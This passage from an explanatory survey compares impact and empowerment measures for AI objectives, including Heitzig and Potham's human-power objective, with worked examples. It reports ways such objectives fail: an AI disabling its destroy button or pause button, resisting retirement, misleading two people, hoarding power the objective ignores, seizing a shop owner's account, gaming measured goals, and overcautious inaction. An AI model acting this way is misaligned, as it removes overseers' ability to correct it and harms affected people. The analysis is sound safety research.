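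Yang and colleagues credit the joint objective to *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues, 2020). That paper's measure treats everyone's actions as a single message and takes the most information this message can carry about the next state, rather than a sum. Suppose a light has two switches, one for each person, and flipping either switch changes the light. If each person decides at random whether to flip, without knowing the other's choice, each person's own action carries 0 bits about the light, although their actions together carry 1 bit. The joint score can therefore be high even if neither person can control the outcome alone. Van der Heiden and colleagues designed the measure to help teams with a shared reward coordinate, but a user and a bystander may not share one.

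Either version also requires the assistant to know what each bystander can do, which is much harder outside a small grid.

### Fixed people and small grids

The simulated people never adapt to the assistant. A real bystander could ask for the box to be moved, complain to the user or start using another route. These responses might reduce the loss, but a bystander who gives up on the hallway might lose more in the long run. Yang and colleagues kept the people's behaviour fixed to show that disempowerment can arise even in a simple setting.

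Fixed behaviour is also a problem for the measure, because effective empowerment is close to 0 for people this predictable. To avoid this, the experiments estimate effective empowerment differently from its definition. The program tries each of a person's possible first actions equally often, then has everyone, including the assistant, move at random for the remaining steps. It records how much the first action reveals about that person's final position.

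The estimate therefore reflects where the assistant has left the boxes, but not what the assistant would do next. It wouldn't rise for an assistant that always reopens the hallway on request, and it might not fall for one that locks doors at random every morning. The argument for using empowerment instead of reachability was that empowerment detects such losses of control, but these experiments barely test that.

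The score also counts only the positions the bystander can reach within three steps. In a larger building, a blocked hallway might force someone to take a short detour or cut them off from something an hour away, and three steps may be too few to show which. The team without a meeting room can still walk wherever it likes, so a score based on position would not count its loss.

Applying the measure to realistic tasks requires better estimators and a decision about which features of the world count. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) presents a method for maximising empowerment in complex control problems and finds that the results are sensitive to how the world is represented. Choosing a representation is especially difficult when the measure covers a bystander, because the designer has to decide which changes matter to someone the assistant was not built to serve.

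## Combining many people's power into one measure

An AI that maximises the sum of two people's empowerment can take influence from one of them whenever the other gains more. Heitzig and Potham wanted a rule for combining people's power that restricts such trades, and they derived one from axioms, meaning conditions that a reasonable measure of power should meet. They published a first version in 2025, in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, and revised the theory in August 2026.

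The measure is meant to be the AI's whole objective. The AI has no task reward and forms no beliefs about what anyone actually wants. The measure also has no baseline, so the AI has reason to increase people's power as well as to avoid reducing it. The calculation starts with one person's chance of attaining one goal, then moves to that person's power, everyone's power at one moment, and everyone's power over the long term.

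### From a goal to one person's power

A goal is a set of world states, such as all the states in which the kitchen is clean. The first formula scores how well a person could attain goal g from state s:

C(s, g) = 1 if g already holds in s

C(s, g) = 0 if g does not hold and the world has reached its final state

C(s, g) = γ × expected value of C(next state, g) otherwise

Heitzig and Potham calculate the expected value by assuming that the person pursues g, the AI follows its own policy, and everyone else acts on an average of the goals they might have. C is therefore the probability that the person attains the goal, discounted for delay. The axioms require C to depend only on the probabilities of what happens, to be 0 only for goals out of reach, and to rise when prospects at the next step improve. Many formulas meet these conditions, and Heitzig and Potham chose the simplest. Because C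 is always between 0 and 1, nobody can dominate the total by having unusually intense desires, as they could in a sum of utilities.

The second formula combines a person's goals into individual power, in bits:

I(s) = log₂ [ sum over g of C(s, g)^ζ ]

Someone who is certain to attain whichever of k goals they choose has log₂ k bits of individual power. For the person in the corridor with the gate, with γ at 0.9 and ζ at 2, the sum is 0.81 + 1 + 0.81 = 2.62 when the gate is open, which gives 1.39 bits. When the gate is shut, the person can't reach the right-hand cell, so the sum falls to 1.81 and individual power to 0.86 bits.

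The logarithm comes from an axiom that power in unrelated parts of life should add up. Other axioms require the measure to treat all goals alike and ignore unreachable ones. A preference for reliability requires ζ to be above 1. With ζ at 2, a choice between two certain outcomes scores 1 bit, while a choice among four goals that each succeed half the time scores 0. The drawback of this preference is that an AI can raise someone's score by helping with what is already easy and neglecting what is hard. If a person's chances for two goals change from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.9 and 0.1, the sum of squares rises from 0.52 to 0.82.

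Channel capacity counts all influence over later states, while individual power counts only influence that helps a person attain a goal. In the control panel example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a person has four goals and seven switches that affect none of them. The person can flip one switch or none at each of three steps, so the capacity is 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits. A different interface lets the person attain any of the four goals, which gives 2 bits of individual power, but its capacity is only 3.7 bits. An AI that maximises capacity would provide the useless switches, while one that maximises individual power would provide the second interface.

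The two measures also differ when controls are mislabelled. If someone swaps the labels on two buttons, each button still has a distinct effect, so capacity stays the same. But a person who trusts the labels now gets the wrong result every time, so their individual power falls. Heitzig and Potham prove that individual power is at least as high as capacity for a perfectly rational person who makes a single choice, when ζ = 1. This can fail for people who make mistakes, because mistakes reduce individual power but not capacity.

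### From one person to everyone

The third formula combines the individual scores at one moment:

P(s) = −log₂ [ sum over people h of 2^(−ξ × I_h(s)) ]

Each person adds a penalty to the sum, and a lower total means a higher score. The inequality parameter ξ determines how quickly a person's penalty falls as their power rises. The 2025 version sets ξ to 1, so each extra bit of power a person has halves that person's penalty.

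| Power of two people, in bits | Total cost | Score P | Plain sum of bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 0.125 + 0.125 = 0.25 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 and 1 | 0.031 + 0.5 = 0.531 | 0.91 | 6 |
| 10 and 2 | 0.001 + 0.25 = 0.251 | 1.99 | 12 |
| 10 and 3 | 0.001 + 0.125 = 0.126 | 2.99 | 13 |

If 2 bits pass from one person to the other, the plain sum doesn't change but P falls by more than half. Even if the stronger person gains 7 bits and the weaker loses only 1, P ends slightly lower than it started, and no larger gain for the stronger person can make up for that 1-bit loss. The measure therefore registers a concentration of power when other people lose power as a result.

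This follows from an axiom that Heitzig and Potham call disempowerment focus, which says that adding a person with unlimited power must not change the score. A person's contribution to the score must therefore shrink towards zero as their power grows. Heitzig and Potham list inequality aversion as a separate axiom, but their proof hardly uses it. Another axiom says that delaying everyone's goals equally must not change how situations rank. This leaves three possible forms for each person's contribution, and only the one in the formula levels off as power grows.

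The axiom gives a very powerful person almost no protection. Suppose one person has 10 bits of power and another has 2, and an AI could take 5 bits from the first and give the second 0.2. The first person would go from 1,024 attainable goals to 32, and the second from 4 to about 4.6. P would rise from 1.994 to 2.006, so the AI would do it. Heitzig and Potham accept that their aversion to inequality may look extreme, and defend it with the idea that everyone has some minimal rights.

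The axiom also doesn't make concentration bad in itself. In the last row of the table, one person has gained 7 bits, the other has lost nothing, and P has risen by almost a full bit. That seems right if the gain is harmless, but it may include power *over* the other person. Suppose Ana can attain any of eight goals, and a neighbour who also has 3 bits acquires the means to block all of them, but would do so under only one in ten of the goals he might have. Ana's chance of attaining each goal is then 0.9, and with ζ at 2 her power falls only from 3 bits to 2.7. If the neighbour's power rises to 5 bits, P rises from 2 to 2.43, although Ana can now attain her goals only if the neighbour lets her. Heitzig and Potham say that they have not investigated people's ability to influence one another's power.

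Suppose everyone starts with 1 bit of power. When ξ is 1, no gain by one other person can make up for someone losing their only bit, but gains by two others can. With three people, P starts at −0.58. If one of them drops to 0 bits and the other two rise to 3, P rises to −0.32. In general, gains by k others can't make up for the loss if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. Protecting one person's only bit against gains by a million others would need a ξ of about 20. At that level, P depends almost entirely on whoever has the least power.

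Inequality aversion doesn't always protect a bystander either. In the hallway example, blocking the hallway raised the user's figure from 0 to 2 bits and lowered the bystander's from 2 to 1. If we treat these figures as individual power, P rises from −0.32 to 0.42, so an AI with this objective would still block the hallway. The user started with less power, and the objective gives more weight to helping the weaker person.

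These comparisons assume that a bit means the same for everyone. Suppose two people have the same abilities, but the designer lists eight goals for one and splits each goal into 128 variants for the other. The first person appears to have 3 bits and the second 10, so the AI weights an extra bit for the first person 128 times as heavily. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that uneven lists can distort the measure, and suggest deriving the goals from the world model's states instead. Someone then has to decide what counts as a separate state, as with relative reachability.

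The score also depends on the number of people. Two people with 3 bits each have a combined score of 2, but if a child with 1 bit is born, the score drops to 0.42. An AI that could influence births would therefore have a reason to discourage them. Heitzig and Potham expect such problems, as well as disputes about who counts as human, wherever the measure covers very large populations.

### From the present to the long term

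The last formula combines P over all future steps and over everything that might happen:

L(s) = −log₂ { expected value of [ sum over t of γ_r^t × 2^(−η × P(state t steps later)) ]^ρ }

γ_r is the AI's own discount factor, η sets how strongly the AI prefers steady power to fluctuating power, and ρ sets how strongly it avoids uncertainty. With η = ρ = 1 and almost no discounting, two steps with P = 2 give L = 1, while one step with P = 4 and one with P = 0 give L = −0.09. The axioms in this part of the theory allow several forms, and Heitzig and Potham picked the one that gives the AI a reason to even out power over time and reduce uncertainty.

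The formula adds a penalty for each step, so a future with fewer steps has a lower total penalty. One step with a P of 2 gives an L of 2, which is one bit more than two such steps give. If the world model stops counting steps after a disaster, the AI can raise its score by making the disaster happen sooner. The worked examples avoid this by treating a coma or the AI's destruction as a state that continues indefinitely.

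The AI chooses each action with a probability proportional to 2^(β × Q), where Q is the long-term power expected after the action. With β at 5, an action whose Q is 1 bit higher is 32 times as likely to be chosen. Heitzig and Potham prefer this to always taking the highest-scoring action because the measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and an AI that maximised it fully might sacrifice them. They also mention a more modest use of the measure, in which an AI helps its user by other means but may take only actions that are not expected to reduce aggregate human power in the long run. That would be closer to the impact measures in earlier sections.

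### How such an AI would behave

Heitzig and Potham derive several kinds of behaviour from the formulas, using small models with one person.

**Limited menus.** An AI that maximises channel capacity would offer as many options as possible. People are more likely to pick the wrong option from a long list, so an AI that maximises individual power stops at about

k = (e^(β_h) − 1)/(ζ − 1)

options, where β_h measures how reliably the person chooses. With β_h at 3 and ζ at 2, this is 19 options, which give the person 2.4 bits. Five options would give 1.8 bits and a hundred would give 1.5. The result is less considerate than it sounds, because with 19 options the person picks the right one only 53% of the time. At the best menu size, the chance of a correct choice is roughly (ζ − 1)/ζ, so a designer who wanted people to succeed 90% of the time would need a ζ of about 10.

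**Requests for confirmation.** Suppose a person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time and has a discount factor of 0.99. If the AI obeys at once, each of the person's two possible goals has a C of 0.89. Asking for confirmation once raises this to 0.964, while asking twice raises it only to 0.958, so the AI asks once. The 2025 version predicted two requests because its formula did not discount the time taken by the first round of answers. Both calculations assume an AI that cares only about the person's present power. A patient AI would ask more often because the person keeps the power to decide until the AI acts. It may therefore keep asking after further requests have stopped being useful.

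**Commitments.** Suppose the AI can do task A or task B, and the person has two buttons. If the AI commits to doing A when the person presses the first button and B when they press the second, a rational person can get either result, so their power is 1 bit. If the AI does one of the tasks regardless, their power is 0 bits. If the buttons have no labels, the person has to guess, and with ζ at 2 their power is −1 bit, so the AI labels the buttons. Heitzig and Potham prove more generally that with one perfectly rational person, an AI that fully maximises the objective can never do better than to commit at the outset to the policy it would have followed anyway.

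In this example, a person can attain 100 goals with the AI's help and 90 without it, and the AI can disable its own pause and destroy buttons. With a discount factor of 0.99, it keeps the pause button working if the person wants it paused less than about one-eleventh of the time. It usually disables the destroy button, because destruction would permanently end its help. It leaves that button working only if it expects the person will almost never press it.

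The 2026 proof gives these powers in bits but then calculates with them as if they were numbers of goals. If we redo the calculation in bits, with ξ × η at 1 and the pause button itself worth 1 bit, the AI accepts the button only if the probability of a pause at each step is below

1 / [ γ_r × (2^d − 1) ]

where d is the number of bits that the AI's help adds. For 3 bits the limit is about 14%, and for 10 bits it is about 0.1%. The more useful the AI is, the less it tolerates being paused, and the estimate of its usefulness comes from its own world model.

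The 2025 version gives a similar example, a pill that puts a person into a permanent coma. For a person with about 100 attainable goals, the AI provides the pill only if the chance that they take it at any step is below about one in a million. As with the destroy button, the AI offers a choice that would reduce the person's power only when it expects them to decline. It might similarly resist someone who wants to retire or to stop using the AI.

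### False beliefs and faulty models

The objective can also reward deception. In another example from the 2025 version, two people each decide whether to insist or give way:

| What they do | First person's chance of success | Second person's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Both insist | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| First insists, second gives way | 1 | 1/3 |
| Both give way | 3/4 | 3/4 |

If their expectations of each other are correct, one insists and the other gives way. If the AI convinces each of them that the other will insist, both give way, because a chance of 1/3 is better than 1/6. With ζ at 2 and ξ at 1, P rises from −3.32 to −1.83, so the AI has a reason to mislead them. Heitzig and Potham are not sure this is undesirable, since the two people do better overall. They suggest that a designer could add a penalty for any gap between what people believe about each other and what the AI's model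 predicts.

That model is also a weak point. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models, leading to "wishful thinking" about how much power people have. An AI whose model overstates people's competence will credit them with power they can't use. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that an AI that maximises goal attainment can game which goals are counted.

An AI would also need a world model for each new situation, and language models could write these. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) tested how well five language models do this. For nine simple games with known rules, 134 of the 135 generated world models ran correctly, but only 28 had the same structure as the reference. Most errors added something, such as bids that the rules did not allow. In open-ended situations, four of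 the five language models more often left things out.

In one case, a robot in Riyadh is arranging seats for a dinner. The host wants mixed tables, but a member of the venue's staff wants separate ones. One language model produced a world with five possible endings, and another produced a world with two. A person who could choose freely among the endings would have 2.3 bits of empowerment in the first world and 1 bit in the second. Some of the variation is legitimate, because a situation can have several reasonable descriptions. Djaffal and colleagues did not measure how much the differences change empowerment or an AI's behaviour.

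### No limit on the AI's own power

P includes only people, so nothing in the objective limits the AI's own power. In an example from the 2025 version, an AI opens a series of boxes, each containing switches that control parts of the world. People can read the labels on fewer than half the switches in each box. The AI hands over those switches, which increases people's power, and keeps the rest, because handing over switches that people can't use would delay the next box. It ends up controlling more of the world than they do. If the next box opens only after someone has used the remaining switches, the AI uses them. A more realistic case is an AI that does research and shares all its findings, some of which only it can understand.

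Heitzig and Potham reply that it is debatable whether such an AI is a problem if people's power grows along with its own. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales likewise asks separately what would have to be true for AI empowerment to lead to human disempowerment. Heitzig and Potham's reply is reasonable as long as the AI keeps to its objective, but the scores are based on that assumption, because C is calculated with the AI following its own policy. An AI that could overrule everyone but never does would score the same as a weak AI that gives people the same abilities. If the objective has a flaw or someone tampers with the AI, the more powerful AI is far more dangerous.

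An appendix to the 2026 paper offers a partial remedy, in which the designer makes the AI assume that it may break down at any step. Suppose an assistant can either do everything for a person or teach them. If it does everything, the person has 4 bits of power with its help and 0 without it. If it teaches them, they have 3 bits with its help and 2 without it. With η, ξ and ρ at 1 and γ_r at 0.99, we can express each future as the constant level of power that would give the same L.

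| Assumed chance of permanent breakdown at each step | Does everything | Teaches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 bits | 3 bits |
| 2% | 0.5 bits | 2.3 bits |

The AI prefers to teach once the assumed chance is above roughly 0.1%. Heitzig and Potham recommend assuming a chance greater than 1 − γ_r, which is 1% here. The designer can set the assumed chance higher than the true risk, but the AI still needs an accurate picture of what people can do alone.

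The appendix also suggests making the AI assume that it may become corrupted and start to minimise human power. Corruption would do more harm if the AI had more power, so the AI would have an indirect reason to limit its own power. This is the closest the theory comes to an own-power measure. Heitzig and Potham have not worked out how strong the effect would be, or whether it would also make the AI less willing to help.

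### From proofs to experiments

The proofs show that the axioms imply the forms of I and P, and that the behaviour described above follows in small models with an exact description of the world. Heitzig and Potham offer other predictions as hypotheses they have not formally analysed. One is that the AI would follow social norms, because people can plan better when others behave as they expect. Another is that it would usually divide resources equally, though this depends on how resources turn into power. If power in bits equals the square of a person's share, splitting one unit equally between two people gives each of them 0.25 bits, and P is −0.75. Giving it all to one person raises P to −0.58, so the AI would do that.

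The 2025 version includes the only experiment so far. In a gridworld, a locked door separated a person from a goal that the AI did not know. The AI's objective used ζ = 2, ξ = 1, η = 1.1 and β = 5, and treated every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the AI learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The experiment had only one person, so it could not test how the measure handles inequality. It also had no off-switch or opportunity to deceive anyone. Whether the learning method would work in larger worlds is unclear. The AI's policy affects people's power, which in turn determines the AI's reward, and Heitzig and Potham have not proved that this loop converges.

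They call for tests with real people in large, safety-critical environments, and for independent attempts to break the whole approach. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a check that designers could run on a system already in use. It compares how often users achieve the goal they are pursuing (p) with how often they would achieve it by chance (q):

p × log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) × log₂[ (1 − p)/(1 − q) ]

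If users have ten equally likely goals and succeed 90% of the time, against 10% by chance, the result is 2.5 bits. This is a lower bound on how much information the outcomes give about users' goals. A falling figure could mean that users are losing control, but the figure is also above zero when they do *worse* than chance, so evaluators need to check the success rate as well. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues advise against rewarding an AI for a high figure, because this would give the AI a reason to distort the measurement.

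## The measures compared on five cases

We can compare the measures by scoring them all on the same events in one small world. An AI runs errands for a person, H, who owns a shop. A third party, T, owns another shop on the same street. Each bit of power is one independent yes-or-no choice. H has 3 bits: whether to spend from the shop's account, whether to send out the van, and whether to open the stockroom. T has the same three choices in the other shop, and the AI has 2 bits of its own. If the AI does nothing, these figures do not change.

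- **Seizure.** The AI takes control of H's account and van. It can also borrow against the account, so it gains 3 bits while H loses 2.
- **Handover.** The AI gives the account and the van to T, who can also borrow against the account.
- **Destruction without gain.** The AI closes the account and wrecks the van.
- **Unused capacity.** The AI collects computing power and passwords that give it five more choices, but uses none of them.
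- **Shared gain.** The AI sets up an online ordering system that gives all three of them one more choice.

| Case | Power of AI, H and T afterwards | Change in AI's power | H's loss | Change in sum for H and T | Change in inequality-averse score | Change in sum for AI and T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure | 5, 1, 3 | +3 | 2 | −2 | −1.32 | +3 |
| Handover | 2, 1, 6 | 0 | 2 | +1 | −1.04 | +3 |
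| Destruction | 2, 1, 3 | 0 | 2 | −2 | −1.32 | 0 |
| Unused capacity | 7, 3, 3 | +5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +5 |
| Shared gain | 3, 4, 4 | +1 | 0 | +2 | +1 | +2 |

The inequality-averse score is the P of Heitzig and Potham, with ξ at 1.

These scores are stand-ins for the published formulas. They leave out the goals, the discounting and the predictions of how people will behave.

Adding bits also assumes that the choices are independent. If two people have keys to the same three locks, each has 3 bits when the other stays away, but together they control only three locks. Heitzig and Potham note that even independent abilities don't simply add up in their combined score once there are several people.

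### What each score misses

The AI's own power doesn't change in either the handover or the destruction, so both score 0, although H loses two of three choices each time. An own-power measure could register these losses if the AI had a use for the account or the van, or if T took orders from the AI, but neither is true in this world. The score is highest for the unused capacity, where nobody has lost anything. This fits Turner and colleagues' reason for penalising gains, which is that people must remain able to correct the AI. An own-power measure that counts only losses would score 0 in all five cases, because the AI never loses any power.

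H's loss is 2 in the first three cases, so the score doesn't show whether the AI, T or nobody now controls the account. That matters if H wants it back. The score also counts only H's loss. If the AI had taken T's account and van and given them to H, H's loss would have been 0.

The unweighted sum rises by 1 bit in the handover because T gains 3 bits and H loses 2. An AI that maximised this sum would carry out the handover even if it had no other reason to.

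The inequality-averse score falls in all three harmful cases, but it falls less for the handover than for the destruction. An AI that had to choose between the two would therefore give H's property to T, which leaves T with 32 times as many possible outcomes as H. The score would still fall by 1 even if T's power were unlimited. Raising ξ to 2 makes T's gain matter less, and the changes become −3.00 for the handover and −3.09 for the destruction. Changing ξ does not affect the result for the unused capacity, because the score covers only people.

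The sum of the AI's power and T's detects the handover but gives the destruction a score of 0. Like any joint total, it would also give 0 if the AI took 2 bits from T and kept them. It counts the shared gain as 2 bits instead of 1, so penalizing the sum would discourage useful work more than penalizing the AI's own gain would.

### Power that nobody has used yet

The unused capacity harms no one until the AI uses it, so whether to penalise it depends on what the AI could do with it. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, define one agent's power over another as the damage it could do by turning hostile for a single step:

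power of j over i = i's expected reward if j acts as usual − lowest expected reward j could cause by changing one action

In one example, two agents each choose between a risky action and a safe one. The risky action earns 3 if the other agent cooperates and 0 if it attacks. The safe action earns 2 either way. The other agent therefore has a power of 3 over an agent that takes the risk and 0 over one that doesn't. If an agent subtracts λ times this power from its reward, the risky action is worth 3 − 3λ, so the agent plays safe when λ is above 1/3. It would make the same choice if it expected an attack with probability λ, so λ can be interpreted as that probability.

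To apply this definition to the shop, we replace reward with bits. The AI starts with a power of 2 over H because it could seize or destroy the account and the van. Unlike AUP, this score includes abilities the AI had from the start. If the new passwords also open H's stockroom, the AI could leave H with nothing, and the score rises to 3. If they only give access to rented computers, the score stays at 2.

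Li and Dennis designed the measure to make teams robust. For example, workers on an assembly line produce more than they would alone, but any one of them can stop the whole line. In a simulated kitchen, agents trained with the penalty gave one another less power than agents trained only on the task. An impact measure would apply the same formula to the AI's power over people.

The formula covers only one hostile step, so it can miss a threat that takes many steps to carry out. It also compares the AI's possible actions with one another. If H would lose the same amount whichever action the AI took, the formula gives the AI 0 power over H, however large the loss.

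### Objectives with both terms

Adding the AI's gain to H's loss gives totals of 5, 2, 2, 5 and 1 for the five cases. The shared gain now has the lowest score, and the sum detects all four of the other cases. Several published objectives combine an AI's own power with someone else's, but not always to limit the AI.

Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016), in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, wanted computer-game companions that could help a player without being told the player's goals. Their companion picks the action with the highest expected value of:

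0.5 × player's empowerment + 0.2 × companion's empowerment + 0.3 × transfer empowerment

Transfer empowerment measures how much the companion's actions can influence what the player perceives, so it keeps the companion close enough to help. In a simple dungeon game, the companion shot an enemy that was threatening the player. When the companion and the player were both about to die, the companion sacrificed itself to save the player.

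The companion tries to increase its own empowerment, and the player was able to shoot it, so it tended to stay out of the player's line of fire. Guckelsberger and colleagues corrected this by making the companion ignore any player action that would probably kill it. An AI rewarded for its own power would have a similar reason to avoid anyone who could switch it off.

Two years later, in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018) turned the companion into an enemy by making the weight on the player's empowerment negative. They weighted the character's own empowerment at 0.5, the player's at −0.5 and transfer empowerment at 0.1.

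The table applies both sets of weights to the five cases, with H as the player. It leaves out transfer empowerment, which the cases don't specify. The last column uses the companion's weights but makes the weight on the companion's own power negative, as in an impact measure.

| Case | Companion: own 0.2, H 0.5 | Enemy: own 0.5, H −0.5 | Impact rule: own −0.2, H 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure | −0.4 | +2.5 | −1.6 |
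| Handover | −1.0 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| Destruction | −1.0 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| Unused capacity | +1.0 | +2.5 | −1.0 |
| Shared gain | +0.7 | 0 | +0.3 |

The companion ranks collecting unused capacity above setting up the ordering system. It also favors seizing H's account and van if doing so gains more than 5 bits. Changing one sign removes both problems, and the shared gain is then the only case that scores better than doing nothing.

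None of the three columns includes T. In the dungeon game, the enemies' empowerment did not count either, so the companion received no penalty for killing them. Under the impact rule, the AI could make T far more powerful without penalty, as long as H lost nothing.

### Penalties and hard limits

Under the impact rule, a high enough task reward can outweigh the penalty for harm. With these weights, the penalty for a seizure is 1.6, so the AI will carry one out if it earns a task reward above 1.6. A designer could instead set limits, for example that the AI may gain at most 1 bit and that H may not lose anything. The AI then picks the permitted action with the highest reward. Of the five cases, these limits permit only the shared gain, however much reward the others would earn.

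Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, argue that designers should use limits for requirements that are not negotiable. Part of their case is mathematical, since there may be no penalty weight that leads to the best permitted choice. Suppose H is willing to lose up to 1 bit, and the AI has three plans:

| Plan | Task reward | H's loss | Reward minus penalty, with weight c |
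|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reorganise H's deliveries | 4 | 1 | 4 − c |
| Take over H's deliveries | 10 | 2 | 10 − 2c |

With a limit of 1 bit, the AI reorganises the deliveries. With a penalty, reorganising them is never the best choice, and the AI instead takes them over if c is below 5 and does nothing if c is above 5.

This makes it risky to start with a high weight and lower it until the AI does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that a designer who lowers the weight in fixed steps could go straight from an AI that does nothing to an unsafe one. In this example, smaller steps wouldn't help, because no weight in between makes the AI both safe and useful.

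Even when a suitable weight exists, finding it can take many attempts. In one example from Ramirez and colleagues, a neural network had to have at least half of its parameters set to zero, and finding a good fixed penalty weight took seven training runs. They demonstrate an alternative that adjusts the weight during training, much as Overman and Bayati adjust λ while an agent is acting. In another test, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of the 20 fixed weights they tried came within a percentage point of that target. With an adjustable weight, 15 of the 20 step sizes came that close, and accuracy at the target was 84%, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest.

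An adjustable weight doesn't guarantee that every action stays within the limit. In the delivery example, the weight would settle around 5, and the AI would alternate between taking over the deliveries and doing nothing. H's loss would average 1 bit, as required, but it would be 2 bits half the time. Meeting the limit only on average may be acceptable for a classifier's predictions, but if the loss is permanent, the AI has to rule out the takeover before comparing rewards.

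Limits are also easier to check than penalty weights. If a designer promises that H will lose no more than 1 bit of power, anyone who can measure H's power can test the promise. Raising the limit to 2 bits is a visible change, while lowering a penalty weight can have the same effect but look like routine tuning.

A limit on impact doesn't require measuring large harms as precisely as a penalty does. Naiff and Goel point out that, under a limit, an impact measure has to be accurate mainly for actions within the permitted range. If the limit is 1 bit, it doesn't matter whether a disaster scores 50 or 500, as long as the AI knows it is over the limit. With a penalty, a large enough reward could outweigh a score of 50 but not one of 500.

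However, a limit gives the AI no reason to reduce losses that fall within it. If H may lose up to 1 bit, the AI will take 0.9 bits from H for a trivial reward. A designer can prevent this by also penalizing losses within the limit. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty alone is better for soft preferences and for quantities with no clear threshold. Power measured in bits may be one of these quantities, since there is no obvious reason to allow a loss of 1 bit and forbid one of 1.1. They also warn that a model can break a limit in use even if it met that limit on its training data.

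Sometimes no available action stays within the limit. Heitzig and Potham mention this risk for a rule that people's long-term power must never fall. If H's van is about to break down no matter what the AI does, H's power will fall and every action breaks the rule. Measuring losses against inaction avoids this, because doing nothing then always scores 0.

Ranking objectives in a strict order is an option between a penalty and a limit. Guckelsberger and colleagues suggested this for their companion, with the player's empowerment first and its own last. Nayebi does it with weights that rank the off-switch above the AUP penalty and both above the task. For the AUP penalty to take priority over the task, its weight must satisfy:

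weight on low impact × smallest impact that counts > weight on task × range of task reward

If the task reward runs from −10 to 10 and the smallest impact that counts is 0.01, the first weight must be more than 2,000 times the second. In Nayebi's one-round game, the best policy then has an AUP penalty of exactly 0. A strict order therefore works like a limit of zero. An AI that ranked its own change in power this way would turn down the shared gain, because its own power would rise by 1 bit.

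Nayebi also considers an AI that has learned its objectives imperfectly. The chance that it breaks a safety rule in one round is at most

C × (planning error + 4 × error in the learned objective)

where C is smaller when the weights are further apart. But a large weight also magnifies any mistake in the objective it multiplies, so designers can't make the bound as small as they like just by increasing the weights.

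### The cost of counting everyone

The designer has to include T in the measure to detect a handover to T or a theft from T, and the same applies to everyone else the AI might affect. Naiff and Goel suggest a cautious rule that takes the largest individual score as the overall score, so an act counts as impactful if it is impactful to anyone. They expect people to agree about impact more easily than about value, because people who disagree about whether an invasion is good can still agree that it is a major event.

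The rule is hard to satisfy because ordinary acts affect many people. Suppose an errand has a 1% chance of changing any given person's power by more than the rule allows, independently of everyone else. With 10 people on the list, the chance that the errand breaks the rule is about 10%. With 100 people it is 63%, and with 1,000 it is almost certain. Adding up the effects instead doesn't solve the problem. If a delivery route makes a road slightly busier and reduces the power of 1,000 people by 0.01 bits each, the total is 10 bits, five times what H loses in the seizure.

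Teaching is a good example because it is meant to increase someone's power. Suppose H asks the AI to give T ten bookkeeping lessons, which raise T's power from 3 bits to 4. Without the AI, T would have taken an evening class and reached 3.6 bits. R, a professional bookkeeper on the same street, falls from 3 bits to 2.7 because T no longer needs R's services. If T had taken the evening class instead, R would have fallen to 2.8. For the one-step baseline, suppose each lesson contributes equally to the difference the AI makes.

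| Baseline | T's gain | R's loss | All changes count, limit 0.2 | All changes count, limit 0.5 | Only losses count, limit 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 1.0 | 0.3 | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| Inaction throughout | 0.4 | 0.1 | forbidden | allowed | allowed |
| Inaction for one step | 0.04 per lesson | 0.01 per lesson | allowed | allowed | allowed |

With a limit of 0, the AI can't teach under any baseline, even if only losses count, because R always loses something. Selling and hiring cause similar problems. If the AI sells H's old van to T, another buyer may miss out. If it helps H hire an assistant, the assistant gains an income, and another shop may lose the chance to hire them.

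The one-step baseline allows the lessons but also allows harm in small steps. With a limit of 0.2 bits per step, the AI could take 2 bits from H in ten steps. The baseline of inaction throughout prevents this by counting the total. But the effects of the lessons can keep growing after they end. If T uses the new skills to open a second shop three years later, T's gain may pass the limit, and the AI then has a reason to undo it. Naiff and Goel warn that reversing old changes can do severe harm, because people have made decisions that depend on them. They suggest comparing plans with inaction over a limited period. If the period is five lessons, T's gain is 0.2 and R's loss is 0.05, but the count starts again with the next five lessons, so the AI can still do harm spread over several periods.

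This problem also gets worse as the AI gets better at prediction. Lindner and colleagues observe that an AI that can forecast the consequences of its actions in detail will find more effects to penalise, and so has more reason to do nothing. An AI that can't foresee R's loss would teach T. Making the AI worse at prediction is not a good solution, because it needs to predict well to avoid serious harm.

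Counting only losses would remove the restriction on T's gain and on unexpected benefits. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, an AI finds a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air while doing its task, and a penalty on all change would discourage this. A related standard, *non-obstruction*, requires that switching the AI on leaves a person no worse off, whichever goal in a chosen set they have. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) analyses it alongside other definitions of human control. Non-obstruction allows the lessons if it applies only to H and none of H's goals suffer, but forbids them if it applies to everyone and R's goals include keeping T as a customer.

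Naiff and Goel also propose restricting only high-impact acts whose value is low or very uncertain. This rule would usually allow teaching, but it would restrict locking someone up on a model's prediction that they might commit a crime. However, the AI would then have to judge the value of each act, which impact measures were partly meant to avoid.

A narrower approach counts only the power that third parties gain *over* someone else, as Li and Dennis define it. Suppose T, once trained in bookkeeping, could make H lose at most 0.2 bits in one step by winning over one of H's customers. With a limit of 0.5 bits, the AI could teach T. But it couldn't help H hire a bookkeeper, because a bookkeeper with access to the shop's account could empty it and make H lose one bit.
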